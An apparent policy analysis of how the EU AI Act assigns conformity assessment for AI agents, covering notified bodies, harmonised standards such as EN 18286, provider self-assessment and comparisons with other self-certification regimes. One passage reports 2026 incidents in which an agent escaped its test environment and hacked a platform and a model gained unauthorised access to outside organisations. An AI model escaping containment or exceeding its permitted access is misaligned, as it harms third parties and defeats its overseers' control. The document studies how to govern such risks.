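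The benefits agent from an independent provider isn't part of a regulated product. Evaluating eligibility for public benefits is on the list of high-risk uses, and deciding claims goes far beyond preparatory work. The provider therefore assesses the agent alone. If the agency commissions the agent and puts it into service under its own name, the agency becomes the provider as well as the deployer, so it assesses the agent it wants to use.

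If the same agent comes from a model developer, the procedure before deployment does not change. After deployment, the AI Office supervises the developer, but the agency remains under its national authority. If the agent starts recovering money too early, the developer may blame the agency's settings and the agency may blame the developer's design, but each authority will have jurisdiction over only one of them.

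Suppose a biometric identification agent searches camera footage for particular people and alerts staff when it finds one. If its provider has private customers, the provider may choose any notified body. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for an EU institution, the market surveillance authority for that field acts as the notified body. For EU institutions, that authority is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

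This arrangement is the closest the Act comes to government pre-approval of an agent. One weakness is that the same authority also has to oversee the system later, and may be slow to find fault with a system it has approved. Another is that the arrangement applies only within the notified-body procedure, so a provider that has applied a full set of standards can choose self-assessment instead, even for a police system. Police would still need permission for each live use under a separate rule.

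When a police system comes from the company that developed its underlying model, Article 43(1) assigns the assessment to the public authority, whereas Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible and requires it to use a designated notified body. The amendment does not explain how to reconcile the two provisions.

A general office agent that writes emails, fills in forms and searches files has no listed high-risk use of its own. But the European Commission's draft guidelines would treat it as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, especially where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting job applications. Many providers of general agents advertise in roughly this way, so if the final guidelines keep this passage,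 providers will have to change their marketing or more agents will count as high-risk.

Suppose the provider properly excludes high-risk uses, but the benefits agency uses the office agent to decide claims anyway. By changing the intended purpose, the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to carry out the conformity assessment itself. The original provider would normally have to help by supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving technical access, but the amended Article 25 removes this duty if that provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its agent into a high-risk system. The agency would then have to assess an agent it did not build, without a right to the documents it needs. A sensible agency would buy a different product, but a local office with a backlog and an existing software licence might not notice that it had become a provider.

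If the office agent is not high-risk, the Act requires no conformity assessment for it. Yet many of the violations that researchers have measured in agents, such as using restricted pictures and copying websites that prohibit it, happen in ordinary office work. A legality mandate that used the Act's categories would miss these violations.

### The result for public-sector agents

O'Keefe and colleagues consider proof before deployment most urgent for government agents that exercise coercive power. Under the Act, providers assess most of these agents themselves, including the benefits agent and systems that examine asylum applications or assist judges. They also assess the systems in point 6 of Annex III, which help police evaluate evidence, assess whether a person may offend or reoffend, and profile people during investigations. The exception is the biometric agent, for which outside review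 depends on the state of the standards.

The Act treats all these systems as dangerous enough to need documentation, testing and registration. But it reserves outside assessors for regulated products and biometrics, so the route depends mainly on the type of product and technology, and little on how much power the state exercises through the agent. The two criteria in Article 43(6) suggest a practical reason, since a general duty to use notified bodies would be pointless if too few of them had the right skills. That is a fair reason to phase in outside assessment, but a weaker argument for starting with a private company's emotion-recognition tool before an agent that can take money from people on the state's behalf.

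To enact what O'Keefe and colleagues propose, a legislator would therefore have to redraw the categories so that an agent's power over people determines who assesses it. Copying Article 43 and adding a requirement to follow the law would not be enough.

### Conduct before the agent reaches the market

Article 43 requires an assessment before a provider places an agent on the market or puts it into service. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a company that uses its own agent to screen job applicants needs to assess it. Article 2(8), in Osborne Clarke's compiled text, excludes research, testing and development before release from the whole Act, except for testing in real-world conditions. Other EU law still applies to the excluded activities.

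Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how much can go wrong in this period. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. According to a summary of that report, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office sent the requests after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

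Lawyers disagree about whether the Act reaches these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Act's provisions on real-world testing are about planned trials with a written testing plan, and nobody planned these break-ins. The exception for real-world testing may therefore not bring the incidents back within the Act, even though the agents broke into real companies' servers. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal investigations could open the same month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

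The inquiry appears to rest mainly on the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, so even if the Commission clearly won, Article 43 would still not cover internal testing. Providers would not have to show an assessor how an agent behaved in development before connecting it to important systems.

The benefits agent could cause the same trouble on a smaller scale. Suppose the provider tests it on a copy of the agency's records, but someone has left the connection to the real letter-sending service switched on. Several hundred claimants receive demands for money they don't owe. Data protection law and ordinary liability might help them afterwards, but conformity assessment would not, because the provider hasn't released the agent yet. A legality mandate could close this gap by applying as soon as an agent gains access to real people's data or to systems outside the provider's control.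 The assessor would then need to check the test environment, since the agent itself would still be unfinished.

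## Harmonised standards and what a presumption of conformity would cover

The AI Act's essential requirements are too broad for an assessor to test directly. Article 15, for example, requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate but gives no figure. The provider of the benefits agent can choose a figure and defend it, or follow a harmonised standard and be presumed to comply. If a legislature added a duty to follow the law, providers would probably want the same arrangement for it. A committee of technical experts would then, in effect, describe what an assessor should accept as lawful conduct.

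### From request to citation

A harmonised standard normally goes through six steps. EN 18286, a quality management standard for AI system providers, was the first standard for the AI Act to reach the last step.

1. The Commission sends the European standards organisations a request that names the legal requirements to cover. For the AI Act it requested standards in ten areas, according to the European Commission's guidance on standardisation: risk management, data, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.
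2. A technical committee writes a draft. CEN and CENELEC created theirs, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies, and Commission officials attend as observers.
3. National bodies and other interested parties comment on the draft in a public enquiry. The German standards body released its English copy, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), on 7 November 2025.
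4. National standards bodies vote on the final text.
5. CEN and CENELEC adopt and publish the standard. They adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, and publicised it on 30 July in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).
6. The Commission reviews the standard against the Act. If satisfied, it adopts a decision and publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. For EN 18286 this was Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October 2026.

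The presumption begins only when the standard is cited in the Official Journal. Between July and October, a provider could follow every clause of EN 18286 without gaining any legal advantage. This gap is also why European Parliament Research dates the standard to October, although CEN and CENELEC published it in July.

### How far the presumption reaches

Under Article 40, a high-risk system that conforms to all or part of a cited standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but only to the extent that the standard covers them. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act, and this annex is the first thing to check when judging a provider's claim. If the Commission cites a standard on logging and the benefits agent conforms to it, the agent is presumed to keep adequate logs. The presumption does not extend to the agent's accuracy or to whether the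 decisions in those logs comply with benefits law.

The presumption is also rebuttable. The European Commission says it "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities to disprove conformity". A provider that uses its own method has to show that the method meets the requirement, but if it has followed a cited standard, the market surveillance authority has to show that the system falls short, for instance by running the benefits agent on a sample of difficult claims. Under the Act, an authority can also give shortcomings in the standard itself as a reason for restricting a system.

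A member state or the European Parliament can also object formally to a cited standard. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Claimants and advice charities cannot object themselves, so they would need to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so. The effect of the shift in the burden of proof will depend largely on the authorities' resources. An authority with two technical staff and several hundred registered systems is unlikely to rebut many presumptions.

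EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system, so it covers less than CEN-CENELEC's claim that it "changes everything" might suggest. A quality management system governs matters such as who approves a design change, how staff keep records, and what happens after a complaint. The 2024 wording of Article 40 made it doubtful that a standard of this type could give a presumption of conformity, because the article referred to the requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2, and Article 17 is in Section 3. The preamble to the European Union's July 2026 amendment refers to standards that give a presumption for "requirements or obligations", which suggests that legislators think such a standard can give one.

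EN 18286 alone does not let the provider of a biometric system choose self-assessment. Article 43 makes that choice depend on standards for the Section 2 requirements, such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Commission has not yet cited any, so the provider still needs a notified body. EN 18286 covers the provider's organisation rather than the product, so a company could follow it perfectly and still sell a face recognition system that often confuses one person with another.

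### Missed deadlines and a shorter procedure

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. After CEN and CENELEC missed it, the Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed, according to European Parliament Research.

The European Commission already knew that the drafts had problems. It later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that about a dozen officials had reviewed all of them in February 2025. The officials' main concerns were the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

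The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the obvious existing international standard for quality management, although adopting it would have been quicker. It found that the standard and the Act understand "risk" differently and that their management systems have different aims. ISO standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people. If the benefits agent wrongly refuses a family's claim and the family does not challenge the decision, the provider may face little risk, but the family suffers serious harm from going without the money. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a provider no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

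In mid-October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the formal vote on a draft if its public enquiry was positive. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

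The obvious objection is that both measures save time by weakening a safeguard. If a draft skips the vote, JTC 21 deals with the comments from the enquiry in the next version. An advice charity might point out that an accuracy test ignores claimants with irregular earnings, and CEN and CENELEC could still publish the standard with that fault. If the Commission missed the fault and cited the standard, providers would get a presumption of conformity based on a test that the charity had already shown to be inadequate. CEN and CENELEC point out that the working groups still see each draft and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. They consulted the bodies that represent consumers, workers and small firms, and describe the measure as temporary.

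The small drafting group adds to an older worry about who writes the standards. In July 2025, before the change, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies" and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the reply from the European Commission (2026). But two days later the Ombudsman announced a request for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

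By 21 October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had not finished any of the other standards, so their end-of-year target looks hard to meet. Providers have a little more time, because the duties for Annex III systems start in December 2027. The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. At that speed, a standard published in the summer of 2027 could still give a presumption of conformity from the day the duties start, but providers would have only a few months to redesign anything that failed.

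### Common specifications and codes of practice

Article 41 lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards organisations reject its request for standards, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that depart from the request or do too little to address fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard in the Official Journal and none expected within a reasonable period.

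Common specifications give the same presumption as harmonised standards, but only for the requirements they cover. A provider may use another solution but must justify it as at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard for the same requirements, it must repeal the corresponding specifications.

The missed deadlines appear to meet one of these conditions. But the European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In the meantime, it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would help the benefits agent's provider decide what to test, but the provider would still bear the burden of proof.

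Codes of practice give no presumption either. The Act provides for codes on general-purpose AI models and on the labelling of AI-generated content. According to Recital 41 of the European Union's amending regulation, these codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Legislators therefore considered it unnecessary for the Commission to approve them by a formal implementing act, and removed its power to do so. There is some logic in this, since a harmonised standard acquires its legal effect through a formal Commission decision, and common specifications are themselves formal acts. Without such a step, companies could help write a document that then shifted the burden of proof in their favour.

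A developer of a general-purpose model can still rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance with its own duties under the Act. As of October 2026 there was no standard it could follow instead, because the Commission had not requested any for these models. But the code would not help the provider of a benefits agent built on such a model. The agent is a high-risk system, and its provider has to meet separate requirements whatever code the model's developer signed.

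### Whether a standard could define legality

Nothing that JTC 21 writes today could create a presumption that an agent follows the law in general, because the Act contains no such requirement for a standard to cover. Suppose a legislature added one. The case against letting a standard define it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Technical standards suit properties that a laboratory can measure.
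2. Whether conduct is lawful often depends on judgement.
3. A private committee has no authority to decide what the law means.
4. A presumption of conformity would therefore let a private committee narrow the law.

The European Commission's own criteria support the claim about measurement. Before citing a standard, officials check it against a list that the Commission described to the Ombudsman. The standard's text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties rather than a company's competence or resources. A clause such as "the agent shall treat claimants reasonably" would fail this check.

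But the Commission has already gone beyond measurable product properties, since a quality management standard regulates a company rather than a product. The draft of EN 18286 has a clause headed "Identifying regulatory requirements", according to the contents page published by DIN. Such a clause can require a provider to have a procedure for finding the applicable law without itself stating what that law is. Test design is also fairly easy to standardise. A committee can specify how to draw test cases, how many to run and how to count a breach, even if lawyers supply the correct answers. The claim about measurement therefore rules out a standard that defines lawful conduct in general terms, but not one that prescribes how to check for it.

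Legality often requires judgement, though some rules require much less of it than others. Comparing dates is usually enough to establish whether the agency started recovery before the appeal period ended, but deciding whether repayment would cause hardship requires judgement, however much technical detail a standard contains. A standard could reasonably include tests for rules that require little judgement if the legislature has named the law and somebody with authority has settled its meaning. For hardship, its tests could at most check that the agent notices the issue and passes the case to a caseworker.

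The objection about authority seems to me the strongest premise, and the Commission largely concedes it. The Commission calls standardisation a private, market-driven activity and, in its checklist, tells committees to avoid interpreting legal requirements. Corporate Europe Observatory also commissioned a paper in which an outside lawyer argued that the EU's treaties and Charter of Fundamental Rights require transparency and participation rights in standard-setting. It sent the paper to the Commission in May 2025.

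It is hard to tell how representative JTC 21 is. In a questionnaire that its inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts, which is some evidence against the charge that industry dominates the committee. However, the "independents" may include consultants with corporate clients, and the membership list does not include affiliations. A headcount also does not show who has the time to write drafts and attend every meeting.

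The EU funds four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers in standard-setting. The consumer body has experts in every JTC 21 working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits it with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. The environmental body mostly monitors the work. None of the four exists to represent welfare claimants, though the trade unions come fairly close. A committee could therefore be well balanced by the usual measures and still include nobody who has had to repay a benefit.

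*James Elliott Construction* (2016) began when a Dublin building contractor sued its supplier over crushed stone that had damaged a youth centre. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. The EU court held that it could, because a standard that the Commission has requested and cited forms part of EU law, even though a private organisation wrote it.

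The ruling supports both sides. Judges, rather than the committee, make the final decision on what a standard means. The court also stressed the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting in detail and check the result. Afterwards, the Commission revised its procedures and moved citations from the information series of the Official Journal to the legislation series. Yet the same reasoning confirms the critics' concern that a private committee's text can have legal effects.

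Under the ruling, the EU court interprets harmonised standards, while national courts decide what a national Benefits Act means. If a European standard restated the national rules on income, both could end up interpreting what is supposed to be the same rule. A single European text also could not state the rules for all 27 member states, because their benefits differ.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the European Commission for copies of harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, that standards bodies sell. The court found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to read the law that affects them. EN 18286 is also on sale, but the Commission accepts that it has to disclose standards that form part of EU law.

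The Commission does not think this applies to the drafting stage. It argues that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, notes that the court took no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. On the Commission's view, a claimant could read the finished test for a benefits agent but might never learn why the committee left out people with irregular earnings, or who argued for that. This is a minor problem for a standard on kettles, but it would be hard to defend for a standard that helps determine whether the state may take someone's money.

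Strictly speaking, a presumption of conformity would not narrow the law. It would apply to the provider's duty under the legality mandate, while the Benefits Act would continue to bind the agency. A family that the agent wrongly turned down could still appeal, and the tribunal would apply the Act rather than the standard.

The replies protect the meaning of the law, but they do less for the people who depend on its enforcement, because a standard could still narrow the law in practice. If the standard tests 40 kinds of unlawful instruction, providers will train their agents on those 40, and an authority that wants to act on another kind will first have to rebut a presumption. Many claimants never appeal, either because they trust the letter or because they cannot face the process. A court can correct the standard only after somebody brings a case, which may take years.

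### A standard for the benefits agent

A standard can avoid most of these difficulties if it prescribes how to check the agent and leaves others to determine what the law requires. The table shows one possible way to divide this work for the benefits agent.

| Question | What a standard could contain | Who would have to supply the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Which laws apply? | A procedure for keeping a dated register of the provisions the agent must follow | The legislature, which names the laws |
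| What do they mean? | A rule that each entry must cite its source, and a time limit for updating it after a judgment | Courts first, then official guidance |
| How should an assessor test the agent? | Methods for drawing varied cases, keeping them secret from the provider and counting breaches | Benefits lawyers, who agree the correct answers |
| How many errors are acceptable? | A formula for the number of test cases needed to support a given limit | The legislature or a public authority, which sets the limit |
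| How should the agent react to an illegal order? | Test scripts in which the assessor plays a manager who wants money recovered early | The legislature, which lists the orders the agent must always refuse |
| What happens in unclear cases? | A format for referring the case and recording the agent's reasons | A caseworker, and a tribunal on appeal |

Suppose, in the earlier example of irregular income, that the standard itself required providers to divide yearly income by twelve, and a court then rejected that method. The agent would be applying the law wrongly, but its provider would keep the presumption until an authority rebutted it or the Commission changed the citation. Benefits rules often change every year, but revising the standard could take years, given that the first AI standard took almost three and a half years from request to citation.

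If the standard instead required the provider to update its register within, say, 30 days of a judgment and then retest the agent, nobody would need to amend the standard. The provider would replace the formula, and an agent that still divided by twelve would fail the new test. The same design would work across member states, because each could fill the register with its own law.

A provider might keep a perfect register and still sell an agent that doesn't comply with it, so the standard would have to give the tests as much weight as the paperwork.

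A legislator could add some protection by separating the requirement that the provider maintain the register and carry out the tests from the requirement that it ensure the agent follows the named laws. A cited standard could give a presumption of conformity with the first requirement, but no standard would give one for the second. If the agent started recovering money too early, an authority could then act on the breach without first having to discredit the standard. Article 40 already limits a presumption to the requirements a standard covers, so the new statute would mainly need to keep the two requirements apart and rule out a presumption for the second.

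Providers would probably dislike this, since the presumption would no longer protect them where they face the greatest risk. Some might decide the standard was not worth following. The legislature could respond by making the testing method compulsory, but that would put technical detail into law, which would be slow to update when methods improve. I would still accept that drawback for an agent that can take money from people, but perhaps not for one that sorts office email.

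The provider of the benefits agent currently has no cited standard for any of the requirements on the system itself. It can use EN 18286 to organise its quality management, but it has to devise its own tests of accuracy, oversight and robustness and judge for itself whether the agent passes them.

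## Self-assessment by the provider

Annex VI of the EU AI Act sets out the self-assessment procedure in four short paragraphs. The provider checks its quality management system, then the technical documentation, and finally whether the agent's design and monitoring match that documentation. Annex VI does not require the provider to show its assessment to anyone outside the company. The declaration of conformity, CE marking and registration follow under other articles.

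### Annex VI applied to the benefits agent

The provider first checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17. A duty for agents to follow the law would also require the provider to track changes in the law. Someone at the provider would have to read new judgments and amendments, decide within a fixed time whether they affect the agent, and have the power to hold back a release. The file is weak if it contains a good procedure for this that nobody has used. For example, if the benefits rules an agent applies changed four times last year, an inspector should find four legal reviews in the change log, with names and dates.

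In the second and most important check, the provider examines the technical documentation to judge whether the agent meets the Act's requirements. Annex VI does not require new tests for this check, so the judgment can only be as reliable as the tests the provider has already run and documented. Nannini and colleagues think an agent provider's basic task is to make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Under a legality duty, the inventory would also include the legal basis and legal limits of each action. For "starts recovery", it would list the power to recover overpayments, the length of the appeal period, and the tests in which a manager told the agent to start early.

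The inventory should also show what enforces each limit. Nannini and colleagues list restricting an agent's powers from outside the language model as one of the special difficulties of agents. If the payment software rejects any recovery dated before the appeal period ends, claimants keep their money until then, even if the manager persuades the agent to recover it early.

In a weak file, the provider often reports tests of the wrong thing. O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish between evaluating a model alone, evaluating it as part of a larger system, and evaluating a person who uses it. The provider might report that the language model scored very well on a law exam, but the model took that exam without access to a payment system or pressure from a hurried manager. An inspector should also worry if the tests predate the current version, or if one accuracy figure covers both simple claims and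 those with several layers of exceptions.

The third check compares the documentation with how the provider designed the agent and plans to monitor it. Most monitoring plans are designed to detect breakdowns, but a legality duty would require one that detects lawbreaking. The provider of the benefits agent could track how often tribunals overturn the agent's refusals, and how many illegal instructions it receives and rejects. If the agent reports no illegal instructions in a year, the agency may have given none, or the agent may have carried them out. A plan that relies on complaints is weak because many claimants never complain. An unexplained mismatch is also a bad sign, such as documentation that requires unclear cases to be referred to a caseworker and logs that contain no referrals since March.

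This last check compares the agent with its documentation, so a provider can pass it with an agent that misreads the statute, as long as the documentation describes the agent accurately.

The provider then signs the declaration of conformity. Under a legality duty, the declaration would also have to name the laws the agent follows, the date of the version tested and any known exceptions. An inspector could not check a declaration that says only that the agent "complies with all applicable law".

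The CE marking needs no change, though a legislator might want a line of text beside it, since a buyer could easily think the marking means that the agent obeys benefits law. The register entry could repeat the list of laws so that advice charities can see it. An inspector can also compare the entry with the provider's sales brochure with little effort, and would know that one of them is wrong if the entry describes a tool that "supports" caseworkers while the brochure advertises decisions without staff.

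### Knowledge, speed and cost

The best argument for self-assessment is that the provider knows the agent better than anyone else. It has the design history, the failed versions and the engineers who remember why they added a particular rule, while an outside assessor sees mainly what the provider shows it.

The provider can also test continuously and could run thousands of test claims every night, whereas an outsider would normally assess one version and come back after a major change. If a court rejects the agency's method of calculating income on Monday, the provider can replace the formula, repeat the tests and release a corrected agent by Friday. If the provider had to wait a month for an assessor, the agent would stop working or go on making unlawful decisions in the meantime.

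The published cost estimates date from 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), the study behind the proposal, gives a higher figure of €29,277 per system, which includes human oversight. The Commission counted human oversight separately as a cost to users. A company without a quality management system would spend another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

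None of these figures includes the cost of a duty to follow the law, which could easily cost more than the Act's own requirements. If two benefits lawyers each spent half an hour per claim on 1,000 test claims, at €100 an hour, the agreed answers alone would cost €100,000. The lawyers would cost the same whoever ran the assessment, but once the provider has the answers, it can reuse them in nightly tests until the law changes.

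### The provider's own reading of the law

The main objection to self-assessment is that the provider assesses its own reading of the law and gains from a lenient one. Suppose a statute allows recovery of an overpayment only from claimants who should reasonably have noticed it. Even a provider acting in good faith could decide that anyone who received a payment letter should have noticed. Its agent would then recover more money and refer fewer cases to staff. The agent would also pass every test, because the provider would have used the same reading to write the correct answers.

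O'Keefe and colleagues point out that somebody has to decide explicitly how an agent should interpret the law, including whether it should follow a statute's wording or its purpose. In self-assessment, the company that makes these design decisions also judges them. The customer is unlikely to object, since the agency gets the money.

Fines and later inspections should make the provider more careful, but their effect depends on the chance of getting caught. If a company faces a maximum fine of €15 million and a 1% yearly chance of detection, its expected fine is at most €150,000 a year. A lenient reading could well be worth more than that to the provider of a widely used agent.

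### What testing found that the documents missed

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) carried out a self-assessment from beginning to end on a facial emotion recognition system used in an art installation, where a film changes with the viewer's expression. They used a questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that covers six dimensions of trustworthiness, and assessed two of them, reliability and fairness.

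The original emotion-recognition software was no longer maintained, so it had to be rebuilt before testing. The rebuilt model classified about 54% of faces correctly across four emotions, roughly twice the rate of guessing. Tests then showed that its confidence was about 27%, where 25% would mean no preference among the four. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability across the options, was 1.38, and the maximum for four options is ln 4, or about 1.386. The model barely favoured one emotion over another for any face, and the accuracy figures in the documentation had hidden this. Annex VI consists largely of checking documents, so a provider could follow it faithfully and miss a fault of this kind.

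Autischer and colleagues then redesigned the model and added training images with information about age, race and gender. Accuracy rose to 68% and confidence to 79%, and they concluded that the system met the questionnaire's criteria for both dimensions. This is decent evidence for self-assessment, because the people asking the questions could also fix the problems they found, whereas an outside assessor might only have failed the system.

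The study also shows how much discretion an honest assessor has. Autischer and colleagues left out other dimensions that carried the same level of risk because they lacked time. The model's accuracy was 46% for people aged 70 and over, against more than 68% for younger groups. They documented this gap and reasoned that older people were not the installation's main audience, but their final assessment still described the demographic gaps as acceptable in all tested categories. They also counted the model's higher confidence as an improvement, although it was now about ten points above its accuracy, which suggests the model had become overconfident.

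These limitations are probably acceptable for an art installation. But a provider facing a delivery deadline could apply the same reasoning to claimants with irregular earnings, who are a minority and hard to find data on. The study covers one small system and does not claim compliance with the AI Act, which would currently require a notified body to assess an emotion recognition system anyway.

### Deciding whether the law applies

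A provider must first decide whether it is subject to the duty. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, shows what can happen when companies make this decision themselves. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish the results. But the employer judges whether its tool "substantially assists" its hiring decisions, and therefore whether the law applies, so two employers with identical software can reach opposite conclusions depending on how much weight they say they give to its scores.

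For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the documents of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no report uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover it, or is ignoring the law. Of 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

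The published results were suspiciously good. The audits compared how often a tool selected candidates from different groups, and in US practice a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that threshold. Some auditors' clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

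The city was poorly placed to correct any of this. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller on two years of enforcement. The responsible city department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the auditors phoned the city's hotline with test questions about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

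Providers make a similar choice when they claim the exemption in Article 6(3) of the AI Act, but they have to register and document their reasoning, so an inspector can check for both. A legality mandate should require the same from any provider that decides its agent is outside the duty. Otherwise, an inspector who found no assessment of the benefits agent could not tell whether the provider had broken the rule or decided that it didn't apply, just as no one can tell when a New York employer's website has no audit.

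### How often self-declared goods fail

Most household electrical goods enter the European market on the manufacturer's own declaration, so laboratory tests give some idea of how reliable such declarations are. But regulators usually test products they expect to break the rules. For example, the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Inspection of Home Electronics 2025* (2026) covers mainly low-cost products, and the European Commission's *Electronic products tested for hazardous substances* describes a campaign in which authorities from 13 countries bought cheap gadgets for an average of €10 each.

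For *Product Safety Baseline Compliance Research* (2023), Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) tried to test products that people commonly buy. Buyers chose popular models in 15 categories, some of which, such as scented candles, do not carry the CE marking.

Two trade bodies have also supplied data, and both have an interest in results that show poor compliance. The TIC Council represents testing and certification companies, which sell the alternative to self-declaration. *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023), published by Nemko, which also certifies products, describes the Council's 2022 study. The study randomly sampled self-declared electrical goods from shops in seven countries. LightingEurope (2025) represents lighting manufacturers, which compete with the cheap online sellers whose lamps it tested.

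| Source | Selection | Products tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish Chemicals Agency | By risk | 209 | 63 (30%) contained too much of a restricted substance |
| European Commission | Cheap gadgets | 173 | 91 (53%) failed, including for markings and documents |
| OPSS | Popular products | 700 | 340 (49%) not fully compliant, 81 (12%) in a way that could cause harm |
| Nemko, on the TIC Council study | Random, from shops | 120 | 85 (71%) failed, 28 (23%) dangerously |
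| LightingEurope | By risk | 15 | All failed safety tests |

The failure rate depends heavily on how the tester selects products and what counts as a failure. OPSS's *Product Safety Testing Sampling Protocol Programme*, which funds tests for local authorities, recorded failures in 80% of 583 products in 2024–25, a far higher rate than OPSS found among popular products. The most useful figure for a legislator is probably the 12% of popular products that could cause harm, although OPSS warns against applying its results to the whole market.

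Dangerous failures rose from 17% in 2012 to 23% in 2022, according to *Consumer Goods in the EU* by BMTA, which is a testing industry body like the TIC Council. But neither organization's account of the study gives results for a comparison group of certified products. The figures therefore show that many self-declared products fail, but not how many would have failed with a certificate.

The CE marking was a poor guide to compliance. In the Swedish inspection, 83% of the products that exceeded the limits in the EU's directive on hazardous substances in electronics carried it. Where a product was sold seemed to matter in the Commission's campaign, where 49 of 69 products bought online failed, compared with 37 of 104 bought in shops. OPSS found a much smaller difference between online and shop purchases.

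A company that bids for a government contract has more to lose than an anonymous seller of €10 torches, so the provider of the benefits agent would probably take its declaration more seriously. But a lenient reading of "reasonably" could go undetected for years, whereas a laboratory can find lead in a torch within a day.

### Trading firms and their algorithms

Investment firms that trade by algorithm work under a stricter form of self-assessment. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires each firm to review its systems and its overall compliance with the law on algorithmic trading once a year, and to issue a validation report. The regulation's provisions on *Resilience of Trading Systems* require the firm's internal auditors, if it has any, to audit the report, senior managers to approve it, and the firm to correct every deficiency identified. The firm must also test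 whether its systems can cope with twice the peak message traffic of the previous six months.

Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority has checked how firms apply them. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* examined the latest self-assessments and validation reports of ten trading firms of different sizes. Some firms had not addressed every element of the rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The law firm A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025) reports improved self-assessments but also outdated policies, poor documentation and uneven oversight by compliance staff. Although ten firms are too few to estimate a failure rate, the review suggests that self-assessments improve when a regulator reads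 them but still have gaps.

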